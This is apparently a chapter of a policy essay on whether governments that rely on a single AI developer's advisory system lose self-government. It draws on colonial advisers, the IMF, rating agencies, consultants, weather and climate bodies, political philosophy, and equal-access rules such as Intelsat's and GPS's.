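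The Colonial Office in London did not want to run the Malay states. In 1878 John Douglas, the colonial secretary in Singapore, reminded the British Residents in *The Colonial Secretary to Her Britannic Majesty's Residents* that they were there "as advisers, not as rulers". Hugh Low, the Resident in Perak, answered privately that "we must first create the Government to be advised". A year later he had authority over 600 to 700 armed police. The Resident in neighbouring Selangor reported that the Sultan was only too willing to let him hold power.

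The Residents became the de facto rulers, as Tan concludes in a thesis on the period. When four of the states formed a federation in 1895, their rulers promised to follow a Resident-General's advice on all administration except matters of Islam, according to the text in the *Directory and Chronicle* (1915). Matters of custom had previously been excepted too.

London could dismiss a Resident at any time, but it depended on the Residents and the governor for most of what it knew about Perak. Its instruction that Residents advise and not rule had little effect. The board of a consortium could be in a similar position with the staff who ran its AI system.

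### The same advice to Egypt, with and without a threat

Britain twice advised Egypt to abandon Sudan, then an Egyptian possession, the second time with a threat. British troops had occupied Egypt in 1882, but the Khedive, its hereditary ruler, and his ministers still governed. In November 1883 rebels in Sudan destroyed an Egyptian army. Evelyn Baring, Britain's representative in Cairo, described what followed in *Modern Egypt* (1908), which he published as Lord Cromer. He first passed on London's advice in mid-December. Egypt's prime minister, Cherif Pasha, refused in writing, and Baring told London that no argument would change the ministers' minds.

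By 4 January 1884, three weeks of British advice had achieved nothing. That day the foreign secretary, Lord Granville, replied with a threat that Baring could use if he needed it. While the occupation lasted, Egypt had to follow British advice on important questions: "Ministers and Governors must carry out this advice or forfeit their offices." Cherif resigned three days later, on 7 January. Baring let the Egyptians know that he would take over the government himself if nobody else formed a ministry, and the Khedive accepted the policy that night. The military news had worsened in the meantime, but it had not persuaded Cherif.

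Baring probably had the better military judgement on his side, since three British generals agreed that Egypt could not hold Khartoum, the Sudanese capital. But a few weeks later he lost an argument with the cabinet in London, even though he was the one with local knowledge. He and General Gordon, whom Britain had sent to Khartoum, wanted to put Zobeir Pasha, a former slave trader, in charge there. The cabinet refused, partly because it expected the House of Commons to censure it. Many years later Baring still believed he had been right, though he conceded that nobody could know. In both disputes, the side that could dismiss the other got its way.

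British advisers also worked inside Egyptian ministries, in a position that *Europe and Africa* describes as "extra-legal". The financial adviser attended cabinet meetings but had no executive powers. Baring wrote that some of the most important British officials could "only advise", but that Britain would probably find a way to show its displeasure if ministers kept rejecting the advice. The most successful of these officials rarely asked Britain to step in. Threats were therefore rare, and an observer might mistake the arrangement for ordinary advice.

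Egyptian ministers did win when Britain chose not to press them. In 1885 Nubar Pasha, Cherif's successor, rejected a British judge's plan for the courts, and the judge went back to India. Egypt accepted an English judicial adviser only after about five more years of complaints about the courts. But Granville's rule that Egyptian ministers had to follow British policy or leave office remained in force. When an MP asked in 1903 whether it still applied, the government replied that its policy had not changed, according to Hansard (1903).

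### The International Monetary Fund with and without loans

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) regularly reviews the economic policies of its member countries, but it lends only to some of them. A government can ignore the advice in a review, but if it borrows, it has to accept conditions, and it may not receive the next instalment of the loan if it breaks them.

For *Is the Fund a Trusted Advisor?* (2013), the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office surveyed national officials and the mission chiefs who lead the fund's visits. In 90% of borrowing countries, officials and mission chiefs were typically in contact weekly or monthly. In countries that the fund reviewed but did not lend to, almost half of the mission chiefs seldom or never had contact with officials outside the formal visit. Governments borrow when they are in trouble, which calls for more contact anyway. Frequent contact also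 does not show whose policies prevailed.

The loans also made officials less open. Some felt that the fund could use anything they admitted against them, and about 60% of mission chiefs believed that officials avoided certain subjects for this reason. Officials much preferred the fund's technical assistance. Countries request most of this assistance themselves, and the fund does not expect to show the reports to its board or the public. If governments knew that a monopoly developer could punish them, they might tell its system less and so get worse advice.

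Officials' opinion of the fund improved markedly after the 2008 financial crisis, when it began advising many countries to spend more. The evaluation office suggested that this softer advice may have been part of the reason. Governments may therefore trust an adviser partly because they like its advice.

International organisations can have power even without such loans. Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), trace this power to two sources. People tend to accept decisions that officials make under impersonal rules, and the organisations hold technical knowledge and information that others lack. Both give an organisation power because it appears neutral. Barnett and Finnemore add that when an organisation shares information among states, it reduces the differences in what they know but can create a new gap between the states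 and itself.

One use of this power is to classify people and problems. The UN's refugee agency influences who counts as a refugee. The World Bank separates "peasants" from farmers and day labourers, and treats only some of them as having knowledge that matters for development. A government that adopts such categories will ask its questions in the adviser's terms, so the adviser influences the agenda before anyone proposes any options.

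Barnett and Finnemore's best evidence that knowledge gives power is the World Bank, which had far more influence on development policy than its share of aid money would suggest. They attribute this to its experts and its reputation for neutrality. But the bank also lends money, and a loan that is small compared with total world aid can be large for the ministry that receives it. The refugee agency's influence may not come from knowledge alone either, since it helps to carry out a treaty.

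### Ratings that regulators turned into rules

Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade how likely companies and governments are to repay their debts. Investors were once free to ignore these ratings. But in 1936 American regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative, and in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission began using approved agencies' ratings to calculate how much capital brokers needed. A bank that thought a rating was wrong still had to follow it. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy calls this official role a "regulatory licence", which agencies can sell even if their ratings contain little information.

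Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis. Investors could compare three large agencies, but the companies that issued the securities paid all three, and all three made similar mistakes.

In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. When Standard & Poor's downgraded the US government in August 2011, bank regulators said the downgrade would not change how much capital banks had to hold against federal debt. Investors bought more of that debt, and yields fell. US government bonds are unusual because investors buy them in almost any crisis, but the episode fits the idea that ratings got much of their power from the rules. A government could give an AI system similar power by requiring officials to use its forecasts.

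### Consultants and the loss of skill

Consultants can have a great deal of influence over governments, even though they have no army and no loans, and governments can choose among many firms. According to *Governing healthcare*, the consulting firm McKinsey gave England's Department of Health a report that set out priorities, specific policies and tactics for carrying them out, and the department adopted all the recommendations over the following years. That does not establish that McKinsey had real authority, because the department might have rejected different advice. *McKinsey and the 'Tripartite Monster'* explains that when McKinsey worked on an earlier reorganisation of the National Health Service (NHS), in 1974, it was one of several expert groups that officials heard.

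Critics worry that a government that hires consultants loses its own skills and then needs more consultants. UTS's *How Australia's government is spending less on consultants* (2025) credits this argument to the book *The Big Con*. GI ACE's *As Bain leaves South Africa, what have we learned about consultancies* reports that a shortage of capacity in South Africa's state institutions increased the need for consultants and gave the firms opportunities to profit. That supports the second half of the argument, that weak institutions hire more consultants, better than the first half, that hiring consultants erodes a government's skills.

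The best statistics come from English hospitals. *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency* (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, 2019) studied acute-care hospital trusts over four years and found that those that spent more on consultants were less efficient. The researchers' summary, CMA Australia's *Management consultants in healthcare do more harm than good*, adds that heavy use predicted heavier use later, and that poor efficiency had not generally led managers to hire the consultants.

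But the University of Bristol's *Improving management consultancy use in the NHS* notes that trusts with more managers used consultants most. If trusts were using consultants to replace missing managers, the reverse would be more likely. The pattern was weaker in trusts with more internal consultants. The hospital studies are therefore better evidence that hiring outside advisers becomes a habit than that it destroys skill, which they did not measure directly. Official records would not settle the matter because, according to the National Audit Office, the British government does not collect data on how it uses consultants.

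Governments can also reduce their reliance on consultants. NHS spending on consultants fell from a peak of £640 million in 2013–14 to £371 million, about 0.3% of the budget, in 2017–18.

### Weather forecasts and climate reports

About 35 states support the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which has made some of the world's most accurate forecasts for decades. It knows far more about next week's weather than any minister, but it can't punish a government that ignores it. National weather services use its forecasts to issue warnings, and local or national officials decide whether to evacuate a town.

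The European weather centre has less authority over evacuations than it appears to, even though a different forecast would often change the decision to evacuate. It could not steer evacuations for long without being detected, because meteorologists compare its forecasts with American, British and other models, and everybody sees the weather a few days later. About a week before Hurricane Sandy struck the US in 2012, the European model predicted that the storm would turn towards the coast, while the main American model predicted that it would head out to sea. Congress later paid for faster computers for the American weather service. Officials must also still judge how much disruption is worth accepting to avoid a given risk.

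The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has no close rival as an official summarizer of climate science, yet it hasn't come to rule. It assesses published research and aims to inform policy without prescribing it. Its member governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. In 2014 they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, so they controlled part of what their adviser could tell them.

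The panel has strongly influenced governments' goals. In 2018 it reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would mean cutting net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by around 2050, and many governments then adopted that year as a target. Their policies have lagged well behind it. Governments also found it easy to keep the decisions for themselves because the panel works slowly, on one subject, from papers that outside scientists can read.

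### Whether knowledge was ever enough

| Adviser | Advantage in knowledge | Force or money behind the advice | Ruler's other sources | Who usually decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malay Residents | Finance and administration, but not local affairs | Troops and police | Local chiefs, whose advice the Sultan could not freely follow | Residents |
| British in Egypt | Finance, law and engineering | An occupying army | Egyptian ministers and officials | Britain, when it insisted |
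| IMF with a loan | Economics, especially where the state is weak | The loan | Own officials, other institutions | Government, within the loan's conditions |
| IMF without a loan | Economics, to varying degrees | Little | Own officials, other institutions | Government |
| Rating agencies | Credit risk, less than many investors believed | Financial regulation | Own analysis, similar agencies | Investors, within the rules |
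| Consultants | Some specialist skills | None | Own staff, rival firms | Government, with some unclear cases |
| European weather centre | Very large on weather | None | Other forecasters | National and local authorities |
| IPCC | Very large on climate | None | Published research | Governments |

Superior knowledge alone did not clearly give an adviser lasting control over a government's decisions in any of these cases. Advisers gained the most control where an army backed them, and governments stayed in charge in the two cases where advisers had the largest advantage in knowledge, weather and climate. Knowledge did give advisers influence over goals, categories and the way people understood a problem. It also made control easier where force already existed, since a British adviser who could persuade an Egyptian minister did not need to call on London.

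The comparison covers only eight cases, which differ in many ways, so it cannot prove a rule. It probably also over-represents visible takeovers, because a treaty, a resignation or a garrison leaves a record, whereas a ministry that slowly stopped forming its own opinions might leave only a series of approved papers. The McKinsey report may be such a case, but the record does not show whether it is.

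A monopoly developer would also differ from the advisers who never came to rule. The weather centre advises only on weather, and the officials who use its forecasts get their advice on economics and law from other people. An AI system could advise on all of these subjects and supply the figures that one department uses to check another. The Residents had a similarly broad remit, but they got it through a treaty and soldiers.

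Speed would matter too. Governments can go through an IPCC summary line by line because the panel produces a full set of reports only once every several years. No committee could review an AI system's answers to thousands of officials a day in this way, even if it had approved the model specification.

The developer would have no army, at least in the advisory scenario, and governments would be freer to refuse it than Abdullah or Cherif were. Its power to withhold access could still give it some of the leverage that the IMF gets from a loan, just as pausing intelligence sharing gave the United States leverage over Ukraine. Every ruler in these cases also had some other source of information, even if he could not always act on it. Cherif knew that he disagreed with Britain and could explain why in a memorandum. History has no close parallel to an adviser that knows more than the government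 on nearly every subject and has no comparable rival, so the fact that knowledge alone did not give past advisers control is only modest reassurance about AI.

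## Whether following better advice gives up self-government

Britain could remove Abdullah and Cherif if they rejected its advice. A monopoly developer's advice might instead be accurate and unbiased, and a government might follow it freely, without fear of losing access. In the approval model, e and α would then both equal 1, and the marginal value of the government's own knowledge, B(1 − eα), would be zero. A government that knew nothing would do as well as one that knew everything. The developer would still have real authority, because different advice would lead to different decisions. Political philosophers disagree about whether the government or its citizens would lose anything.

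### The case that nothing is lost

Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, defends a "service conception", on which authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on the reasons they already have. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out its conditions. Applied to an AI adviser, they give this argument:

1. A government has reasons to act whatever anybody tells it, such as the harm that unemployment does.
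2. It acts on those reasons more reliably by following the system than by working out the answer itself.
3. The system's recommendations rest on those same reasons.
4. Getting the decision right matters more than making it oneself (unlike, say, choosing a spouse).
5. So the government is right to follow the system.

Raz wrote about authorities whose orders create a duty to obey. An adviser creates no such duty, so following one should be easier to justify. Raz also argues that people who follow advice keep their self-reliance, because they use their own judgement to decide whom to follow.

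Democracies already let central banks, constitutional courts and regulators make decisions without direct approval from voters, as *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) points out. Citizens also have an interest in good results. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses the philosopher Jason Brennan's argument that uninformed and irrational people should not have power over others. If a minister rejected an accurate forecast to show her independence, other people would bear the consequences.

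But Raz's argument requires more than good advice. He wrote in 2006 that an authority's legitimacy must be "knowable to its subjects". They need not have checked it, but a reasonable inquiry would have to show them whether the authority is legitimate. Kirby finds other passages where Raz seems to drop this requirement, and argues that he can't hold both positions. Without the requirement, a government could be right to follow a system purely by luck, without its own judgement guiding it. A government in epistemic capture would be in that position even if every answer it got was correct.

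Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, adds that to benefit from following expert advice, people must be better at recognising an expert than at answering the question themselves. Suppose a minister answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly on her own and has two advisers, one right 80% of the time and the other 20%. She gains from following one of them only if she picks the better one more than two-thirds of the time. With a single adviser, she has to recognise which kinds of question it answers better than she does. A record of its inflation forecasts, for example, can help her do that. Rost similarly argues that delegating to central banks works because legislatures can monitor them and take the power back.

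### Knowing best and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing best to having a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006). Even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's skill, as Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, explains. His argument about states runs roughly as follows:

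1. Most people never consented to their government, so its authority needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept.
2. Political decisions are usually also moral ones, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise on moral questions.
3. So knowing best, even if it is real, does not give anyone a right to rule.

Ministers who consult an AI adviser give it no such right, and they stay in office and answer for what they do. But the argument applies if a minister's only defence of a new tax is that the system recommended it, because a citizen who doubts the system's moral judgement then has to obey a law whose justification she can reasonably reject.

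Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider a related complaint about experts who choose an AI's values. They think it more promising to argue that the experts coerce users than that the experts have illegitimate authority over them. But anyone making that argument would first have to show that the way an AI was trained can coerce people. It is hard to see how advice coerces a minister who can ignore it. Citizens are in a different position, because the state will enforce any tax based on that advice.

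Thomas Mulligan objects that Estlund's test would rule out every plausible form of government, including democracy. In Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that majorities also boss people around, and without knowing better. He says a panel of economists that stops voters from imposing a tariff is mostly protecting consumers from the majority.

Estlund answers that democracy doesn't require people to accept that some citizens are wiser than others. But it must make better decisions than a coin flip, which would be just as fair, so he could welcome accurate forecasts to help voters and ministers. His argument is therefore much stronger against letting the AI system make the final decision than against consulting it.

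### Power that nobody uses

A Roman slave with a kind master might do as he liked all day, but only with the master's permission. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, builds an account of freedom on this example. For an AI adviser, it gives the following argument:

1. One agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if it never does.
2. Interference includes misrepresenting options, and removing them by means such as agenda-setting.
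3. A monopoly developer could do both to a government that relied on its system, and nothing would stop it.
4. So the developer dominates the government, however honest its advice is.

In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit mentions the American colonists of the 1760s. The British Parliament had repealed the Stamp Act, a tax they hated, but declared that it could impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists complained that they still had a boss, even if it was "a kindly boss".

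The philosophers Niko Kolodny and Thomas Simpson object that domination would then be everywhere, because any number of people could get together and overpower anybody. Pettit replies that a group that might form does not yet have power over anyone. This reply applies to governments that can compare advice from competing developers, since the developers would have to collude to all mislead a government in the same way. It does not apply to a government with a monopoly adviser, because a single organisation already controls the system.

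Pettit has a harder time explaining why governments may rely on ordinary experts, because a national statistics office could mislead a minister too. But *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit 2016) counts statistics offices and central banks among the bodies through which a state itself acts, so a country's citizens can control them through its laws. Pettit also argues that no international agency or multinational corporation should dominate a people. On his account, the developer's power would be less objectionable if governments could detect and punish slanted advice, even if they still followed all of it.

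### Decisions that the public cannot follow

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, is more concerned with citizens than with ministers. By "algocracy" he means a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how far people can take part in those decisions or understand them. He argues:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
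2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits both.
3. So this reliance threatens legitimacy.

Danaher compares the danger to an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything unless the algorithm plots their route. He thinks people under a state's coercive power need to know more than the purpose of a decision. They must be able to examine and challenge the factors that produce it, though they don't need every detail.

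He concedes that these systems have large benefits. They could help an understaffed tax office find evaders, and if built carefully, they might be less biased than officials. He therefore doubts that people should simply resist the systems.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. This seems right about weather warnings, which hardly anyone thinks illegitimate even though few people can follow the models behind them. But if a family loses its housing benefit and has a legal right to know why, opacity denies it an explanation the state owes it. The paper adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to have such duties, but a minister who relies on one still does.

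### Forecasts, weights and reasons

Suppose a finance minister wants 2% inflation and follows every AI forecast about how to reach it. Voters can still judge her by her goal, and if she can check the forecasts against independent inflation figures, she has given up very little self-government. Her position is similar to that of a plane passenger, described by Viehoff, who follows a doctor's instructions for reviving someone. The doctor needs no moral expertise, because the passenger already has a duty to help. Viehoff also allows that if citizens have democratically accepted a duty to limit infections, a chief scientist may have authority over how to do it.

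Another minister might ask the system to weigh jobs against inflation. Suppose it correctly forecasts that policy A would bring 4% inflation and 5% unemployment, while policy B would bring 2% inflation and 6.5% unemployment. Policy A is better if a percentage point of unemployment is more than 1.33 times as bad as a point of inflation, and policy B is better if it is less. In a labour force of 20 million, the choice affects 300,000 jobs.

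No later event could show which weight is right, as in the earlier example of closing rural hospitals. Viehoff notes that someone who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits, but that people can judge another person's moral record only by their own moral views. Citizens who disagree about jobs and inflation will therefore disagree about which adviser is wise. The minister has let the system's developer settle a question that voters elected her to answer, because she left w to the system.

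The minister might reply that parliaments leave similar choices to central banks. But a parliament can write the bank's goals into law, question its governor and change the law later. She could keep similar control by announcing that w is 1.5 and asking the system to apply it. She would then have to defend policy A as her own choice.

In the last example, a government asks parliament to approve a new way of funding hospitals, and nobody can obtain the reasons for it. The policy may be excellent, and members can still vote it down, but they cannot tell which amendments would improve it and which would ruin it. Estlund compares democratic decisions to jury verdicts, which have moral force partly because the jury has heard evidence and cross-examination. This parliament is more like a jury that has heard only the prosecutor's conclusion. If parliament has a right to the reasons, the objection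 to Danaher doesn't justify the arrangement. Social Europe's *When Algorithms Undermine Democracy* (2025) reports that Swedish public bodies' use of algorithms has already made democratic oversight impossible in some cases.

Parliament can refuse to vote until the developer discloses reasons it is keeping secret, but it has no such remedy if the reasons are too complex for anyone to understand. Rost, who considers a superintelligent system with binding authority, thinks that better institutions alone would not solve this problem. He also warns that several checks on power could fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the system. An adviser without binding authority is a milder case, but a parliament that could not understand the advice would have the same difficulty holding anyone to account for it.

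### Why facts and goals are hard to separate

These examples suggest that the system should supply the facts and politicians should set the goals. That rule is useful, but many answers that seem factual already contain a judgement about goals. Suppose a sea wall would cost €100 million now and prevent €1 billion of damage in 60 years. If the system discounts future benefits by 1% a year, the protection is worth about €550 million today, and the government should build the wall. At 4% a year, it is worth only about €95 million, and the government should not. The engineering and the flood forecast are the same in both cases. The discount rate depends partly on how much the present generation should do for later ones, but a minister may see only the final recommendation.

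Even a single forecast can involve such a judgement. If a project has a 90% chance of costing €1 billion and a 10% chance of costing €30 billion, its most likely cost is €1 billion and its average cost is €3.9 billion. Both figures are accurate, and which one should go at the top of the page depends on how badly the government needs to avoid a €30 billion bill. The minister could ask for the full range of outcomes every time, but she uses the system partly because she has no time to read that much detail.

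Politicians also often discover their goals by learning the consequences of pursuing them. A minister may want 2% inflation until she hears that it means 300,000 fewer jobs. She is right to reconsider, but whoever supplies that figure then has some influence over her goal as well as her method. She can publish the main weights given to competing goals and make the largest moral choices herself, but she can't remove every value judgement from the thousands of estimates behind those choices.

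### Poor states and states without a vote

A poor state may have had little control over its policies to begin with. Suppose its mining ministry has three economists and has always relied on a foreign company's own estimates of what a mineral deposit is worth. An AI system gives the ministry its first competent analysis from another source, which shows that it can ask for twice the royalty. The ministry now depends on the developer, but it can refuse a contract it would once have signed. If the developer has no stake in the mine, the state has become more self-governing in Raz's sense, because it can act better on its own reasons. For Pettit, the mining company now has less power over the state, but the developer has more. The state could spend some of the extra royalties on training economists, or decide that it no longer needs its own.

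Better advice can help a state without helping its people. A dictatorship could use the same analysis to collect taxes more efficiently and spend them on its police. Pettit holds that only states that represent their people have a valid claim against outside domination. *The Domination of States* (2016) disagrees, arguing that an outsider that dominates an unrepresentative state also dominates its people, at least in their power to decide how to constitute their state. An undemocratic government's dependence on the developer could therefore wrong its citizens, even if the government deserved no sympathy.

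A non-member state can also complain that it has no vote on the model specification, though even the consortium's smallest founder has one. Its parliament could set and publish its own value of w, but it could not change the many smaller judgements the system had learned in training. Its citizens might reasonably accept the system's rainfall forecasts but object when the system weighs jobs against inflation the way other countries have chosen.

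## Equal-access rules and what they can prevent

A consortium that gave non-member states no say over the model specification could still promise to treat them like any other customer. Under a rule of *access neutrality*, every eligible government gets the same system on the same terms. A developer could keep part of that promise and break the rest, so a treaty would need several separate rules.

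### What equal treatment would require

Every government would have to get the same model at the same time. If members got a new model six months early, they would have the better adviser in every trade negotiation during those months. Even with the same model, governments might not get equally good advice, because a model trained mostly on English text may serve New Zealand better than Laos.

Prices would have to be equal too, and the wording of that rule would matter. A discount for heavy use is formally open to every government, but in practice it goes to large states. A flat fee of €10 million a year would be a negligible part of Germany's budget and might be unaffordable for a small island state.

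A rule that forbids a developer to refuse or slow service as punishment is hard to apply because it depends on motive. The developer could put a ministry at the back of the queue and blame a shortage of chips. The treaty could avoid that argument by fixing the order of the queue in advance. A ministry would then only have to show that it had waited longer than its place allowed.

The developer would also have to stop one government's queries from benefiting another. Queries can reveal a plan even if none of them is secret. If a finance ministry asked forty questions in a week about devaluing its currency, the number alone would be valuable to a rival. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a new American contract clause that deals with this problem and defines "government usage context" as information that exists because the government used an AI system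 and that reveals, alone or in combination, how the government works or what it is doing in private. A consortium's rule would have to cover training as well, because other customers might benefit if the next model learned from the finance ministry's questions, even if nobody had shared them directly.

The last requirement is that the system behave the same way whoever is asking. Governments have different goals, and useful advice has to reflect them, so a workable rule would let answers depend on what a government tells the system but not on which government it is. If Chile and Norway sent the same file about an invented country's fishing quotas, the answers should differ no more than if Chile had sent it twice. Separate instances keep negotiators' files apart, but they could still break this rule if the developer gave each one different standing instructions.

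*Content neutrality* requires that the advice itself not favour a party, ideology or interest. A developer can satisfy either kind of neutrality without the other. For example, a system that advised every government to cut tariffs, whatever its circumstances, could still be access-neutral, while a balanced system that the developer sold only to governments it favoured would be content-neutral but not access-neutral.

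### Satellites, positioning signals and telephones

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that MacAskill took as his model, had a legal duty to serve everyone. Under its permanent treaty of 1971, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), its prime objective was to provide international service "on a non-discriminatory basis to all areas of the world". The board had to set the same rate for all applicants for the same type of use, including telecommunications bodies from countries that had not joined. But the rule left some room for favouritism, because whoever defined the types of use could decide which customers counted as alike.

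The treaty also allowed members to have their own international satellites. A member had to consult the others first, partly to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat, but the other members could only make recommendations. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Regional systems competed with it in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s.

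Competition then forced Intelsat to charge less in rich countries, and the ban on price discrimination meant it had to cut prices in poor ones too, where they would otherwise have been much higher. The ban therefore protected poor customers partly at the owners' expense. Forethought gives the equal-price requirement as one reason why rich countries stopped supporting Intelsat, which became a private company in 2001.

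Until 2000, the US deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal. Civilians could locate themselves to within about 100 metres, while the US military could do so to within about 20, according to SpaceRef. All civilians were treated equally, but they got a worse signal than the system's owner. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, ended the practice from midnight on 1 May. He also noted that the US had shown it could deny the signal to a single region if its security was threatened. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next satellites without the degrading feature. This would make the 2000 decision permanent and remove an uncertainty that had worried civilian users worldwide, according to the official history *Selective Availability*.

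Other powers kept or built their own systems rather than rely on the promise. Russia already had GLONASS. In 2002, two years after the United States stopped degrading GPS, the European Union approved Galileo, partly because the American military still controlled GPS. China completed BeiDou in 2020. Ordinary phones now use several of these systems at once, so degrading GPS would do far less harm than before. A ban on rival frontier models would rule out this kind of protection.

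Discrimination was also cruder with GPS than it could be with AI. The satellites broadcast to everyone without identifying who receives the signal, so the US could degrade it for a region but not for one ministry. Anyone could check the signal's accuracy by taking a reading at a point whose position surveyors had measured. An AI developer knows which account a question comes from, so it could give one ministry worse answers, and the ministry would seldom have a known correct answer to compare them with.

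Telephone companies have a stricter duty as common carriers. The US Communications Act of 1934 requires them to serve anyone who makes a reasonable request, at just and reasonable charges, and forbids unreasonable discrimination between customers. A customer who suspects a breach can complain to a federal regulator or sue. The duty works well for telephones because the company only carries its customers' words. An AI adviser writes the advice itself, so common carriage would guarantee every government access to the same adviser without making its advice impartial.

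### America's rules on the content of AI

The US government has tried to use its purchasing to regulate the content of AI models' output. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI", which set truth-seeking and ideological neutrality as principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. In the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. The memo exempts national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply it to them too. The memo will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

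The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asked for those judgements or can readily see them. It may therefore allow a slant that the developer states openly or one that arose by accident during training.

Agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, a description of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for the model's standing instructions and the results of bias tests, such as answers to paired prompts on political topics. Vought advises agencies not to demand the model's weights if they can avoid it. An agency would judge neutrality largely from documents the developer wrote.

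Companies objected that they could not comply with the rules. When the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, proposed a standard contract clause, a trade coalition replied that contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). Many contractors resell models that they did not train and cannot change.

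The GSA largely gave way. Its final clause, in force since 19 October 2026, drops most references to "unbiased AI principles" and requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. But the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. A contractor must report within seven days any material change that makes the model significantly more biased or less truthful. The clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

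The executive order and the budget office's memo remain in force. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that on 20 October a senior Pentagon official told military buyers that compliance was mandatory but that they could adapt contract wording to each purchase.

Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, greeted the GSA's retreat with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026). She said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement had been, technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the government to test for bias but objects that "ideological content" can mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks that even the milder wording leaves officials some room to coerce vendors.

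That concern would also apply to a consortium. Under the Intelsat for AGI plan, the members who already control the model specification would probably decide what counts as bias. A content rule could still catch crude cases, such as a system that praised one party's budget and condemned an identical one from its opponents. It would help much less in choosing the discount rate that determines whether a sea wall is worth building, since no rate is neutral.

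### The rules against each route to control

The next table assumes that the developer obeys every equal-access rule in full.

| Route to control | What equal access prevents | What it leaves | Would content neutrality help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal quality | Weaker or later models for some governments | Better advice for countries that the training data covers well | A little |
| Withdrawal | Cut-offs and delays aimed at one government | A shutdown or price rise for everyone | No |
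| Sight of queries | One government profiting from another's plans | The developer's own knowledge of those plans | No |
| A slant common to all customers | Nothing | The whole slant | Yes, if somebody can define and measure it |
| Agenda-setting | Options hidden from particular governments | Options that the system offers to nobody | Partly, though omissions are hard to spot |
| Lost capacity | Nothing | The loss, which may grow | No |

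Equal-access rules work against favouritism because they target differences in how customers are treated, but they don't address a slant that is the same for everyone. Suppose the system advises 100 governments on how far to open their markets to the consortium's AI products, and its advice is always 0.1 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Each government gets the same model on the same day at the same price. If their ministries compare notes, they will find that they were treated alike and may conclude that the system is fair. If the governments instead used 100 unrelated advisers, each wrong by 0.1 in a random direction, the errors would mostly cancel, leaving an average error of only about 0.01. With a shared adviser, the average error stays at 0.1 however many governments pool their answers.

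Strict equality even removes one way of discovering a slant, because all customers get the same slanted advice. If a developer exaggerated the benefits of open markets to only half of its customers, they could discover this by comparing their answers with the other half's.

Equal access could also deepen dependence, because a government has less reason to prepare for losing a service that it expects to keep. The approval model can show roughly how much. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the adviser will be unavailable when the government needs it. With the excellent adviser (e = 0.95, α = 0.6, B = 100), the marginal value of the government's own knowledge is

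B(1 − 0.8eα) = 54.4.

If a treaty reduces that chance to zero, the value falls to 43. When costs rise with the square of E, a government that had kept E at 0.5 will let it fall to about 0.4. If the adviser's aims later move away, so that α drops from 0.6 to 0.3, the government will lose about 17 instead of 14. This effect is modest here but would be larger if the treaty replaced a very unreliable service. The government gains on average as long as α stays at 0.6.

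The history of GPS fits this reasoning. In his statement, Clinton said that one aim of American policy was to encourage people around the world to build GPS into their civilian and commercial activities. A more dependable signal served that aim, and users who built their businesses on the signal became more dependent on it.

None of this makes unequal access better than equal access. A government on a lower tier would keep more of its own expertise only because it was getting worse advice, and in the approval model it would be worse off overall. It would probably also do worse in negotiations with governments on the higher tier. Its weaker AI could still have the same slant as the stronger one, and the developer would keep the power to move customers between tiers.

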